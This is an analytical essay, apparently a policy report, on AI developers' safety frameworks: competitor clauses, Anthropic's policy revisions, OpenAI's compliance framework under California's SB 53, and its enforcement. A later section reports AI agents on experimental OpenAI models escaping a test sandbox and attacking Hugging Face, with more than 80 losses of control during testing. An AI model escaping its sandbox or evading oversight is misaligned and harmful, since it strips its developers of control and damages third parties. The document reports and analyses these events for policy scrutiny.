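| Anthropic can't tell what competitors are doing | Wait for the required safeguards | No duty to delay |

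The last row may matter most, because companies keep many of their safeguards secret and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. When evidence is lacking, the weaker requirement now applies, whereas the old policy kept the strict one in place.

These commitments became more than hypothetical in November 2026, when Anthropic stated that it had met its AI research threshold, in the share-offering filing Zinner describes. While OpenAI and Google are also training frontier models, Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The second commitment requires evidence about every close competitor, so it does not apply if even one has weak or secret safeguards. Probably neither commitment currently obliges Anthropic to delay anything.

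The new policy is firmer in one respect. The old policy's footnote would have let Anthropic lower even its existing filters and security for biological risks, but Anthropic now promises to keep those whatever its competitors do. In April 2026 it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations that the appendix doesn't cover, which is weaker than a commitment. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the promises it still makes unconditionally.

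Anthropic can still take marginal risk into account. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows the company to go ahead even if AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, partly on the grounds that its own models add relatively little. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic promises more disclosure than Google does, but it has not set a limit on how much risk it could justify this way.

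### The collective-action defence

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that no company can make AI safe alone. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, it loses customers, influence and the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The developers with the weakest protections then "set the pace", and the world may end up less safe than if the careful developer had continued.

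Anthropic also argues that some of the safeguards it once expected to need may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND considers its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic openly weakened its promise instead of keeping its old structure and defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, which it says would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

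The defence is more convincing for a long pause than for a filter. A company that paused could lose its place among the leaders, whereas Anthropic says it was able to add its biological safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", and that some other companies then introduced similar filters. A company that acts first can therefore sometimes lead others to do the same, which is a reason not to wait for them.

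The argument also holds only if the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing. OpenAI or Google could say the same of themselves. If every developer thinks it is the responsible one, none has a reason to stop first.

Williams and Freund think the collective-action problem is real, but they conclude that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should push for regulation harder than it had by early 2026. Anthropic's legislative proposal in June 2026 partly addresses this criticism.

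### How small additions become a large risk

GovAI objects to competitor clauses partly because companies know little about one another. Before lowering its safeguards, a company has to establish that a rival's model is as capable as it thinks and that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Anthropic was not sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it could hardly be sure about another company's model. A company that wants to cut costs is also likely to underestimate its competitor's safeguards.

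Even if a developer is right that a competitor's model has weaker safeguards, that doesn't show that lowering its own is harmless. For misuse, the argument works only if criminals know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. A terrorist might never have heard of the most dangerous chatbot and use the most popular one instead. Other harms grow with the number of users. If a second chatbot also gives bad medical advice, more people are harmed. The argument is weakest for loss of control. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, a second such model nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

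The risk can also build gradually. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1 percent, and five developers each consider it acceptable to raise the current risk by a tenth. They weaken their safeguards one after another, each measuring its increase from the risk level the previous developer left.

| Developer | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Increase as the developer measures it | Increase since the start |
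|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00% | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 1.10% | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| C | 1.21% | 1.33% | 10% | 33% |
| D | 1.33% | 1.46% | 10% | 46% |
| E | 1.46% | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |

Each developer has kept to its own rule, but the total risk has risen by 61 percent. After a second round, it would be about 2.6 times the original level. If all five had measured from the original 1 percent, developer A would have used up the allowance and B would have had to keep its safeguards. Allowing marginal-risk arguments while preventing this kind of growth therefore requires a fixed baseline and someone to track the total.

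GovAI calls this gradual process a "boiling frog" dynamic and contrasts it with a sudden race to the bottom, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow to stay competitive. OpenAI's clause offers some protection against a sudden race, since it requires OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the company that started it. But if several companies had the same clause, they could all end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than the weakest company's.

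GovAI's October 2025 brief concluded that companies should not accept comparison with competitors as a best practice without much more analysis and public discussion. Williams and Freund, two of its five authors, were more favorable to Anthropic's version 3.0, though only after studying it changed their rather negative first reaction. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pause commitment and actually pause, which Anthropic believed would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the commitment and use the footnote to escape it, which would reward staff for arguing that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option and welcomed the promise to match competitors' better safeguards.

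They still thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been costly, so it would have shown governments and the public that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A Risk Report that admits an unacceptable risk and then defends the release would not have the same effect.

Their preference for honesty is reasonable if Anthropic would never have paused, and they already thought a pause was unlikely. But the commitment could have been useful even if Anthropic was never going to honour it fully. Anthropic says that the old policy pushed it to develop stronger biological safeguards, because staff treated them as a requirement for releasing new models. The new safety roadmap is supposed to create similar pressure, but its goals are easier to revise. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have replaced some of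 what it gave up with unconditional promises that were easy to keep, such as a minimum number of staff working on the roadmap's goals.

### Has anyone used a clause, and what would SB 53 make of one?

There is no public sign that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has lowered a safeguard by invoking a competitor clause. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue, had "not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to announce any use of its formal clause, but Google has made no such promise, and OpenAI's advisory group can also consider rivals without an announcement. Competitors with weak safeguards may therefore already have influenced decisions that nobody outside the companies knows about.

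SB 53 doesn't forbid competitor clauses, but it would make their conditions enforceable. If OpenAI's clause were in its compliance framework, California's Attorney General could sue if OpenAI lowered its safeguards without confirming what the rival had done or without telling the public. Google's looser wording would give the Attorney General far fewer grounds to sue. A company worried about lawsuits would therefore do better with a vague clause than with a careful one like OpenAI's.

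A competitor clause could also help a developer avoid publicity. If the framework already allows the weaker safeguards, the developer can adopt them without changing its text, so the duty to justify material changes probably doesn't apply. The public might learn of the change in safeguards only from the report on the developer's next model.

The act limits one version of the marginal-risk argument. Its exclusion for publicly available information doesn't apply when the only other source is an AI model, so a developer can't ignore a biological risk on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. The developer still has to address the risk in its framework, although it may decide that weak safeguards are enough.

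OpenAI's compliance framework, from May 2026, has no competitor clause, and its promise not to release a model with unacceptable remaining risk makes no exception for careless rivals. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework, which does have the clause, "remains the foundation" of its approach, but using that clause would not excuse OpenAI from the promise in its compliance framework. However, OpenAI decides how much risk is acceptable and gives no figure for it, so a rival's weak safeguards could still affect its judgement.

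OpenAI kept its escape clause in the document that the law doesn't enforce but left it out of its compliance framework, which the law does enforce. A simple version of the incentive argument would predict the reverse. European law may be part of the reason, because OpenAI also wrote the compliance framework for the EU Code of Practice. According to GovAI, the Code seems to allow comparisons with openly available models for security, but it is less clear whether companies may use them to justify weaker safeguards against misuse. Google may be in a different position, because if it uses its Frontier Safety Framework to comply with SB 53, California enforces the framework's competitor provisions too.

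A clause that satisfies SB 53 might not protect a company from victims' lawsuits. GovAI notes that a developer that adds a safeguard and later removes it because of a competitor can hardly claim it did not foresee the danger. It compares this to the case of a miner who worked in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to make him ill. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine owner liable, even though each could say the miner would have fallen ill anyway.

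## What do developers promise in the documents the law enforces?

OpenAI's compliance framework has thresholds about as low as those in its voluntary framework, but it doesn't require any particular safeguard when a model crosses one. Its firmest promises are about procedure, such as writing down why a risk is acceptable. Anthropic also has separate legal and voluntary documents, and it is clearer about its safeguards in the voluntary one than in its public description of the legal one. California has sued OpenAI over how it tested its models, but under laws older than SB 53.

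### One legal document and one voluntary one

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and said the document would serve "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

OpenAI did much the same on 28 May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework. It designates this document as its framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the European Code. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework to decide how to handle the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond what the law requires.

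Both companies have a practical reason to write two documents. Their own definitions differ from the legal ones, so a single document would need two sets of definitions. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean much larger disasters than California's definition does. OpenAI's voluntary framework applies to models regardless of how much computing power was used to train them, while the legal duties depend on that amount.

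The companies have not completely separated their voluntary policies from their legal frameworks. Anthropic writes that its voluntary policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", and its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes meeting the laws through public documents "including" the compliance framework. OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and its legal framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it approves releases. A lawyer could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the legal framework. But the argument would probably not extend to the whole Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI has said plainly which document is its framework under California law.

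It is harder to tell which documents Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft want the law to hold them to. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) listed one framework each for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in November 2025, before SB 53 applied. Google has since updated its Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta has renamed its own the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which reached version 2.1 in October 2026 according to the references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). Neither title shows the document's legal status. Microsoft's framework has the same name as OpenAI's compliance framework, but Microsoft first published it in February 2025, before California passed its law.

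If a company covered by SB 53 has only one framework, every promise in it is legally binding, so the company can avoid the legal risk of an ambitious promise only by weakening or removing it. A company that also has a voluntary framework can move the promise there instead.

### OpenAI kept the thresholds but not the consequences

OpenAI took several thresholds in its compliance framework almost word for word from its voluntary Preparedness Framework. For example, a model reaches Tier 2 for weapons if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. Both frameworks measure that help against the tools available in 2021. The cyberattack tiers also closely follow the voluntary thresholds.

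| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, middle level | "High": helps a novice create a known threat | Tier 2: nearly identical |
| Cyberattack, top level | "Critical": finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Tier 3: nearly identical |
| What follows at the middle level | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release | "Appropriate" safeguards, and no release if OpenAI finds the remaining risk unacceptable |
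| What follows at the top level | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet its "Critical" standard | The same as at the middle level |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
| May OpenAI lower safeguards because a rival has weaker ones? | Yes, under conditions | No such provision |

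OpenAI did not raise these thresholds when it wrote them into a document that California can enforce, although a simple version of the incentive argument predicts that it would. The compliance framework is stricter in some respects, since it covers smaller disasters and has no competitor clause.

But the compliance framework is much weaker on what happens after a model reaches a tier. OpenAI describes each tier and gives some examples of what a model could do, but doesn't list safeguards for it. The section on safeguards never mentions tiers. There, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations", which it tailors to a model's capability "as appropriate". Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI has committed to different safeguards for each tier, but the framework's text doesn't support this.

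OpenAI reviews the tiers and allows a safety margin when it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is too high, it won't release the model without further safeguards. But OpenAI doesn't say how much risk is too high, so a model could reach Tier 3 without OpenAI having to do anything it hadn't already done at Tier 2.

The compliance framework differs less from the voluntary Preparedness Framework at the middle level than at the top one. At "High", the Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI judge whether its safeguards are sufficient, but it does require the company to have safeguards and its Safety Advisory Group to assess them. At "Critical", it also requires OpenAI to stop developing the model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The compliance framework has no such requirement, even though its top cyber tier describes the same ability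 as "Critical".

The European Code requires signatories to outline the safeguards each tier would need, so METR's template defines the tiers for each risk and then describes the safeguards. OpenAI may do the same in the fuller version of its framework that it gives the European AI Office. That would not help California's Attorney General, because OpenAI has designated the public document as its framework in California.

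#### What OpenAI does promise

OpenAI makes some firm promises in the compliance framework:

- It documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold.
- It treats the result of a single round of capability tests as the least a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.
- It encrypts unreleased weights, monitors them continuously and restricts access to them.
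- It reassesses the framework at least every 12 months, and publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of a material update.

An outsider with the right documents could check most of these promises. But a company could keep all of them and still release a dangerous model with weak filters, as long as it wrote down a justification.

Elsewhere, OpenAI leaves itself wide discretion. It uses tiers to estimate risk "where appropriate and practicable", and "may" ask outside experts for help. It decides whether a model has reached a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. Some of this discretion is sensible, since no single test can show that a chatbot would really help a novice make a weapon. But it would be hard to prove in court that a company had broken a promise to exercise judgment.

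The compliance framework also focuses on released models. It applies to models inside the company only "in some cases", for risks from getting around oversight. This limit became important in July 2026, when experimental models escaped from OpenAI's tests.

#### Who can change the text

OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the compliance framework and helps decide which ones are necessary. Safety staff, the general counsel and other executives can propose changes. OpenAI presents material updates to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". The framework's "Update and approval process" section doesn't make clear who has to approve an update, or whether either board could block one.

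The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Lawyers thus have a more central role in the document that the law enforces. A safety researcher drafting a promise may ask whether it would prevent an accident, while a lawyer also has to ask whether the company could be taken to court for breaking it.

### Anthropic's safeguards are clearest in its voluntary policy

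Anthropic's compliance framework also has risk tiers. Its announcement described "our tiered system for evaluating model capabilities" and, separately, "our approach to mitigations". These descriptions don't make clear whether a model that reaches a tier must have a particular safeguard. Anthropic released the framework through an online portal that made the text difficult to download or copy, which made it harder for outsiders to compare the wording with the voluntary policy.

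Anthropic's voluntary policy is specific about some safeguards. For models past the threshold for helping novices, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, including filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", built for Claude Opus 4. It may change the details but not weaken the protection.

For models that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least this strong to more kinds of use. It also promises to identify the most worrying ways an attacker could use such a model and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them.

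The promise about filters shows that a company can make a specific commitment without tying itself to one technology. Anthropic could replace its classifiers with something better and still keep the promise. If the replacement were worse, an outside expert could in principle test both and find the difference.

Some details of Anthropic's thresholds were never public, even in the voluntary policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related abilities that would lead to stronger safeguards, but shared it only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute. There are good reasons not to publish a list of the most useful steps towards a biological weapon, but without it the public can't check every decision about a threshold.

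Anthropic has other ways to hold itself to the voluntary policy. According to Williams and Freund, a third party reviews each year whether the company has followed its main procedural commitments, and staff can report possible violations anonymously. These checks might expose a broken promise, but they carry no fines. If Anthropic let its biological filters weaken, it would violate its voluntary policy. Whether it would also violate SB 53 depends mainly on what it promises in the compliance framework.

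### How a low threshold can cost nothing

A developer that worries about fines can leave its threshold low and weaken the requirements it triggers. In the earlier model, safeguards cost $300 million, and a high threshold made a developer 60 percentage points less likely to need them. Suppose that crossing the threshold instead requires only an internal review and a memo, which together cost $1 million. Raising the threshold would then save the developer 0.6 × $1 million = $0.6 million on average. Publishing a visibly lax threshold would cost it $60 million in lost reputation, so the developer keeps the low one.

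The low threshold even helps the developer's image. Journalists and politicians who compare thresholds will see that the company notices danger early, and they may not read what it does next. OpenAI's two frameworks would seem about equally strict to someone who compared only their threshold levels.

The wording also changes what the Attorney General would have to prove. If a developer promises to filter questions about pathogens on every model above the threshold, the state only has to show that a model crossed the threshold and had no filter. If the developer promises "appropriate" safeguards, the state has to show that the safeguards were inappropriate, and the developer can call its own experts to testify that they were fine. The state's easiest case would be one where executives released a model after staff had concluded that the risk was unacceptable, but to win it the state would probably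 need internal emails or a whistleblower.

The general promise still has some value despite this gap, because OpenAI would take a serious legal risk if it knowingly released a model that its own staff considered too dangerous. But the promise is much less useful against a company that persuades itself there is no danger than against one that recognises a danger and ignores it.

### The complaints about OpenAI's releases

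The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, first in a February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that a "High" cyber rating required safeguards against deception and sabotage only if the model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown it. Fortune reported that the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

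That dispute was about the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework's wording was ambiguous, but it linked a specific threshold to a specific kind of safeguard. Three months later, OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its legal framework, and that document has no such link. A watchdog making the same complaint today would have to argue that OpenAI's safeguards were not "appropriate". OpenAI may not have intended this, since it also needed a document for Europe before enforcement began there in August.

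In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but did not assign any of them a tier in any of the four risk categories of its compliance framework. It used the Preparedness Framework instead in the reports that accompanied the models.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices aligned with specific legal requirements. That doesn't explain why the tiers were missing.

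The complaint is stronger for some risks than for others:

- **Cyberattacks and biological weapons.** The omission looks mostly formal. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the definition of that level is almost the same as Tier 3, so readers can work out the tier for themselves.
- **Manipulation.** OpenAI could not have assigned a tier, because its framework doesn't define any for this risk.
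- **Loss of control.** The framework defines three tiers, and the Preparedness Framework has no overall assessment that could stand in for them. Its tests for AI self-improvement cover only part of the risk.

OpenAI can also point out that it never explicitly promised to publish a tier for each model. It promised to test whether a model had reached a new tier, to document the results in a report and to publish details "in system cards or in other reporting". A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.

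This defence works less well for loss of control. OpenAI writes in the compliance framework that it currently estimates how severe and how likely harm from loss of control would be. If it made such an estimate for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary by the time it released the model. If it didn't make one, it seems not to have followed its framework. Unless OpenAI published the estimate somewhere other than the system card, the Midas Project appears to have found a breach.

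The allegation also shows that outsiders can notice a missing assessment under a vague framework by reading public documents. But the Midas Project could not have used those documents to show that Astra's safeguards were too weak. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that the law only requires companies to follow through on their rules, and that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

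### California's lawsuit relies on older laws

California's first major legal action against a frontier developer over an AI safety incident followed a cyberattack in July 2026. AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

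SB 53 was of little immediate use. The state said the attack did not meet the act's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and an earlier, stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

The compliance framework does contain one promise that seems relevant. In a list of security measures against insiders, OpenAI writes that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in an isolated environment with limited connections to the outside. The agents escaped from such an environment, but OpenAI could argue that it kept its promise because it had a sandbox with restricted connections, even if the sandbox had flaws. A promise to test the sandbox against its most capable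 models before using it would have given the state a clearer case.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

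Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November, his office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

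Those 80 cases make the missing assessment of loss of control look more serious. OpenAI's highest tier for that risk covers models that work independently for long periods and that monitoring can't reliably catch evading human control. The escapes don't prove that any model had reached that tier, since even a fairly weak model can escape a flawed sandbox. But they are the sort of evidence OpenAI would need to weigh when deciding on a tier.

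Bonta probably chose older laws partly because of what a court can order under them. He is asking for penalties, an injunction and an order that OpenAI remove the danger, while SB 53 mainly provides for a fine. The older laws also let the state rely on everything OpenAI has told the public about its safeguards, without having to show that the company broke a carefully worded compliance framework.

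Bonta had used other powers to influence OpenAI's safety policies before SB 53 took effect. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, his office negotiated concessions that would ensure "safety will be prioritized", according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI needed to satisfy the state because a charity controlled it, which gave Bonta leverage he would not have over an ordinary company.

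There is no public record of a fine under SB 53, or of a European fine over a safety framework. The European AI Office has sent its first requests for information to providers, but it could not enforce their duties until August. Four months is a short time for a regulator to investigate a company and reach a decision, so the lack of European fines is weak evidence of how strict the office will be.

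### Eight minutes of revenue

Even if the state won a case under SB 53, the fine would be tiny relative to Anthropic's revenue. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53, maximum fine | $1 million | About 8 minutes |
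| Three violations, as many as the Midas Project alleges against OpenAI at a minimum | $3 million | About 23 minutes |
| One violation for every day of the quarter | $92 million | About 12 hours |
| European maximum, if a full year's revenue matched the quarter's pace | About $2 billion | About 11 days |

The third row assumes that a court would count each day as a separate violation, which SB 53 neither requires nor rules out. Even then, the fine would be about 0.5% of the quarter's revenue. Delaying a release by a single day to comply with the framework could cost more than the maximum fine for months of non-compliance.

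A lawsuit would hurt a company more than the fine would. The company would have to hand over internal documents, its executives might have to testify, and customers would read about the case. That may be why companies still have their lawyers write their safety frameworks carefully. But none of this happens unless the state sues, and an official with limited staff may prefer to bring cases under laws that offer stronger remedies, as Bonta seems to have done.

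### Does the split protect ambitious promises or keep them out of court?

Anthropic and OpenAI both present their voluntary frameworks as going beyond the law, and keeping these separate from their legally binding documents may help them do so. If a company had to put every safety goal into a legally binding text, its lawyers would probably remove the ones it might fail to meet. For example, Anthropic could hardly promise ambitious research on protecting model weights if the Attorney General could sue whenever a project failed. In a voluntary policy, it can set such a goal and report openly when it falls short.

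Recent events give this view some support. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under its voluntary framework just over three months after it published a separate one for legal compliance. Anthropic announced that it had met the AI research threshold in its voluntary policy. Both companies might have been slower to make these admissions if each admission had created a new legal duty.

However, the need to protect ambitious goals doesn't explain why a company wouldn't promise to continue what it already does. OpenAI has monitored conversations about biology since it released ChatGPT agent in 2025. In its compliance framework, it could have promised to maintain monitoring at least that effective for every model at Tier 2. This would have required little extra work, because the system already exists, and wording like Anthropic's would have left OpenAI free to adopt better technology. Instead, OpenAI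 mentions monitoring as one of several techniques it relies on, without tying it to a tier.

The split also makes it easier to withdraw a promise. If OpenAI dropped the halt on development from its Preparedness Framework, SB 53 would probably not require it to publish a justification, because the halt isn't in the document it designated as its legal framework. Promises that exist only in a voluntary framework therefore mostly lack the protection against quiet withdrawal that Anthropic praised in SB 53. Anthropic chooses to publish a list of changes to its voluntary policy.

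On balance, the wording of OpenAI's compliance framework better fits the less flattering interpretation. OpenAI copied the descriptions of dangerous abilities from its voluntary framework almost unchanged but left out the clearest consequences of reaching them. The public is still better off with a strict voluntary framework and a vague legal one than with the vague legal one alone. But the law adds little to the promises that matter most, which OpenAI keeps because of its reputation and the convictions of its staff, as it did before SB 53.

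The law still partly covers the voluntary frameworks. SB 53 bans developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk in any document, and Bonta argues in his lawsuit that OpenAI's failure to follow its own policies is evidence that it misled people. If that argument succeeds, a company could face penalties for breaking a promise made in any document. Keeping separate voluntary and legal frameworks would then protect companies less, and they would have a reason to make their voluntary frameworks as vague as their legal ones.

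## Did the law cause the changes?

Fear of legal penalties can't be the whole explanation, because developers began loosening their frameworks before any authority could enforce them. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in October 2024, nearly a year before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and added its competitor clause in April 2025. The law has visibly changed some wording since then. But few developers have revised their frameworks, and too much else changed at the same time to tell how much of the loosening the law caused.

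### The laws and the revisions in order

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced each promise from version to version. Most of the revision dates below come from this collection.

| Date | Law | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | |
| 15 October 2024 | | Anthropic allows temporary safeguards in place of a general pause |
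| November 2024 to March 2025 | Three drafts of the EU Code of Practice | |
| 31 March 2025 | | Anthropic splits its AI research threshold in two |
| 15 April 2025 | | OpenAI drops persuasion and adds a competitor clause |
| 14 May 2025 | | Anthropic narrows its security standard |
| July 2025 | SB 53 expands to cover safety frameworks (9 July); the Commission publishes the final Code | |
| August 2025 | European duties begin to apply, but the Commission can't yet enforce them | xAI replaces its draft framework |
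| 22 September 2025 | | Google DeepMind removes numbers from two thresholds and adds one for manipulation |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | |
| December 2025 | | Anthropic publishes its compliance framework (19 December); xAI revises its framework (30 December) |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| February 2026 | | Microsoft halves how often it reviews its framework; Anthropic drops its pause commitment (24 February) |
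| 2 March 2026 | | Anthropic revises the tiers in its compliance framework |
| April 2026 | | Meta lets itself release "high" risk models with safeguards (7 April); Google revises its framework (17 April) |
| 28 May 2026 | | OpenAI publishes its compliance framework |
| 30 June 2026 | | xAI drops its numerical honesty limit |
| July 2026 | | Anthropic raises its AI research threshold in its voluntary policy (8 July) and its compliance framework (24 July) |
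| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce the European duties | |

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. The October 2024 version allowed temporary safeguards instead, but kept a narrower promise to pause training if Anthropic could not protect a model's weights. Zhu found that Anthropic had weakened 47 of the 57 existing promises it changed, counting those it removed or moved to another document. The revision is hard to explain as preparation for a Californian law, because Newsom had made one less likely by vetoing SB 1047 about two weeks earlier.

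SB 53 did not cover safety frameworks until July 2025. According to Senator Scott Wiener's press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the bill already protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster, and the amendments added the duty to publish safety protocols. That month, a California Assembly committee also proposed requiring capability thresholds in those protocols. Until the start of July, companies had some reason to expect that no state law would survive, because Congress was considering a ban on state AI regulation. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ban.

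The changes OpenAI made to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 don't fit well with the idea that it was preparing for European law, although the timing makes that explanation possible. The AI Act had already passed, and the third draft of the Code had come out the month before. OpenAI also could not yet know that it would be able to write a separate document for regulators, so it might have expected them to hold it to the framework. But it dropped persuasion from the framework three months before the final Code required developers to cover manipulation. It also kept its promise to halt development at the "Critical" level, which a company worried about enforcement would probably have removed first.

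Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision is a more plausible example of a company changing its framework in anticipation of the law. The company removed the numbers from two thresholds one week before Newsom signed SB 53, when it could see that California might soon enforce such documents. But it also added a manipulation threshold, which gave it more to comply with, and in its next revision, after SB 53 took effect, it strengthened more promises than it weakened.

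### Karnofsky's account

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky worked with METR to develop the idea behind policies like Anthropic's. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full time in January 2025. In February 2025, he started pushing for what became version 3.0 of the policy.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says he was worried about the next two thresholds, which covered novel weapons and dramatically faster AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. People generally understood the policy to mean that Anthropic would by then have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could plausibly do that in time only by pausing development, potentially for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect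 would be much the same.

Anthropic's policy would therefore have required it to pause or slow down on its own if it had declared that a model had crossed either threshold. Karnofsky thought this could be extremely damaging to the company and would bring the public little visible benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but wished it were not in that position.

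Karnofsky agrees with Anthropic that the policy worked much better for biological filters, which needed help from many busy teams with other priorities. Publicity also discouraged staff from weakening the filters. When someone proposed a change, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain it in its next public report on these safeguards. This is evidence that disclosure can hold a company to a strict promise, as supporters of SB 53 hope.

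Karnofsky concluded that a public goal is most useful if it is ambitious but achievable. Robust filters met both criteria, but protection from state-backed attackers did not. Anthropic's staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He also worries that focusing on weight theft led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security work.

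He attributes the revision "first and foremost" to learning from such design flaws. He rejects the idea that Anthropic had only just realised that strong regulation was unlikely, and he doesn't list legal liability among his reasons.

Karnofsky's account supports the general mechanism behind the incentive argument, since a threshold that was burdensome to cross gave Anthropic a reason to rewrite the policy and make crossing it less burdensome. But Karnofsky felt this pressure when no law enforced the policy. It came from the promise itself, which staff and outsiders took seriously. Anthropic resembled the company in the earlier model that would lose $400 million in reputation by breaking its word, and so had a reason to prefer a high threshold even without a fine.

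A legal duty could still change how a company responds to the pressure. Under SB 53, a developer that dishonestly reports a model as below a threshold risks a penalty for a misleading statement, but it can raise the threshold without anyone's permission. The law should therefore push companies away from misreporting their findings and toward rewriting their thresholds. Karnofsky's account can't confirm this, because it describes a time before the law.

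### How far to trust him

Karnofsky led the policy's rewrite, so he has an interest in presenting the old version as flawed. One commenter also complained that critics were ignoring Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage. His description of the pressure is one of his main arguments for the revision, though it might also look like an admission against his own interest.

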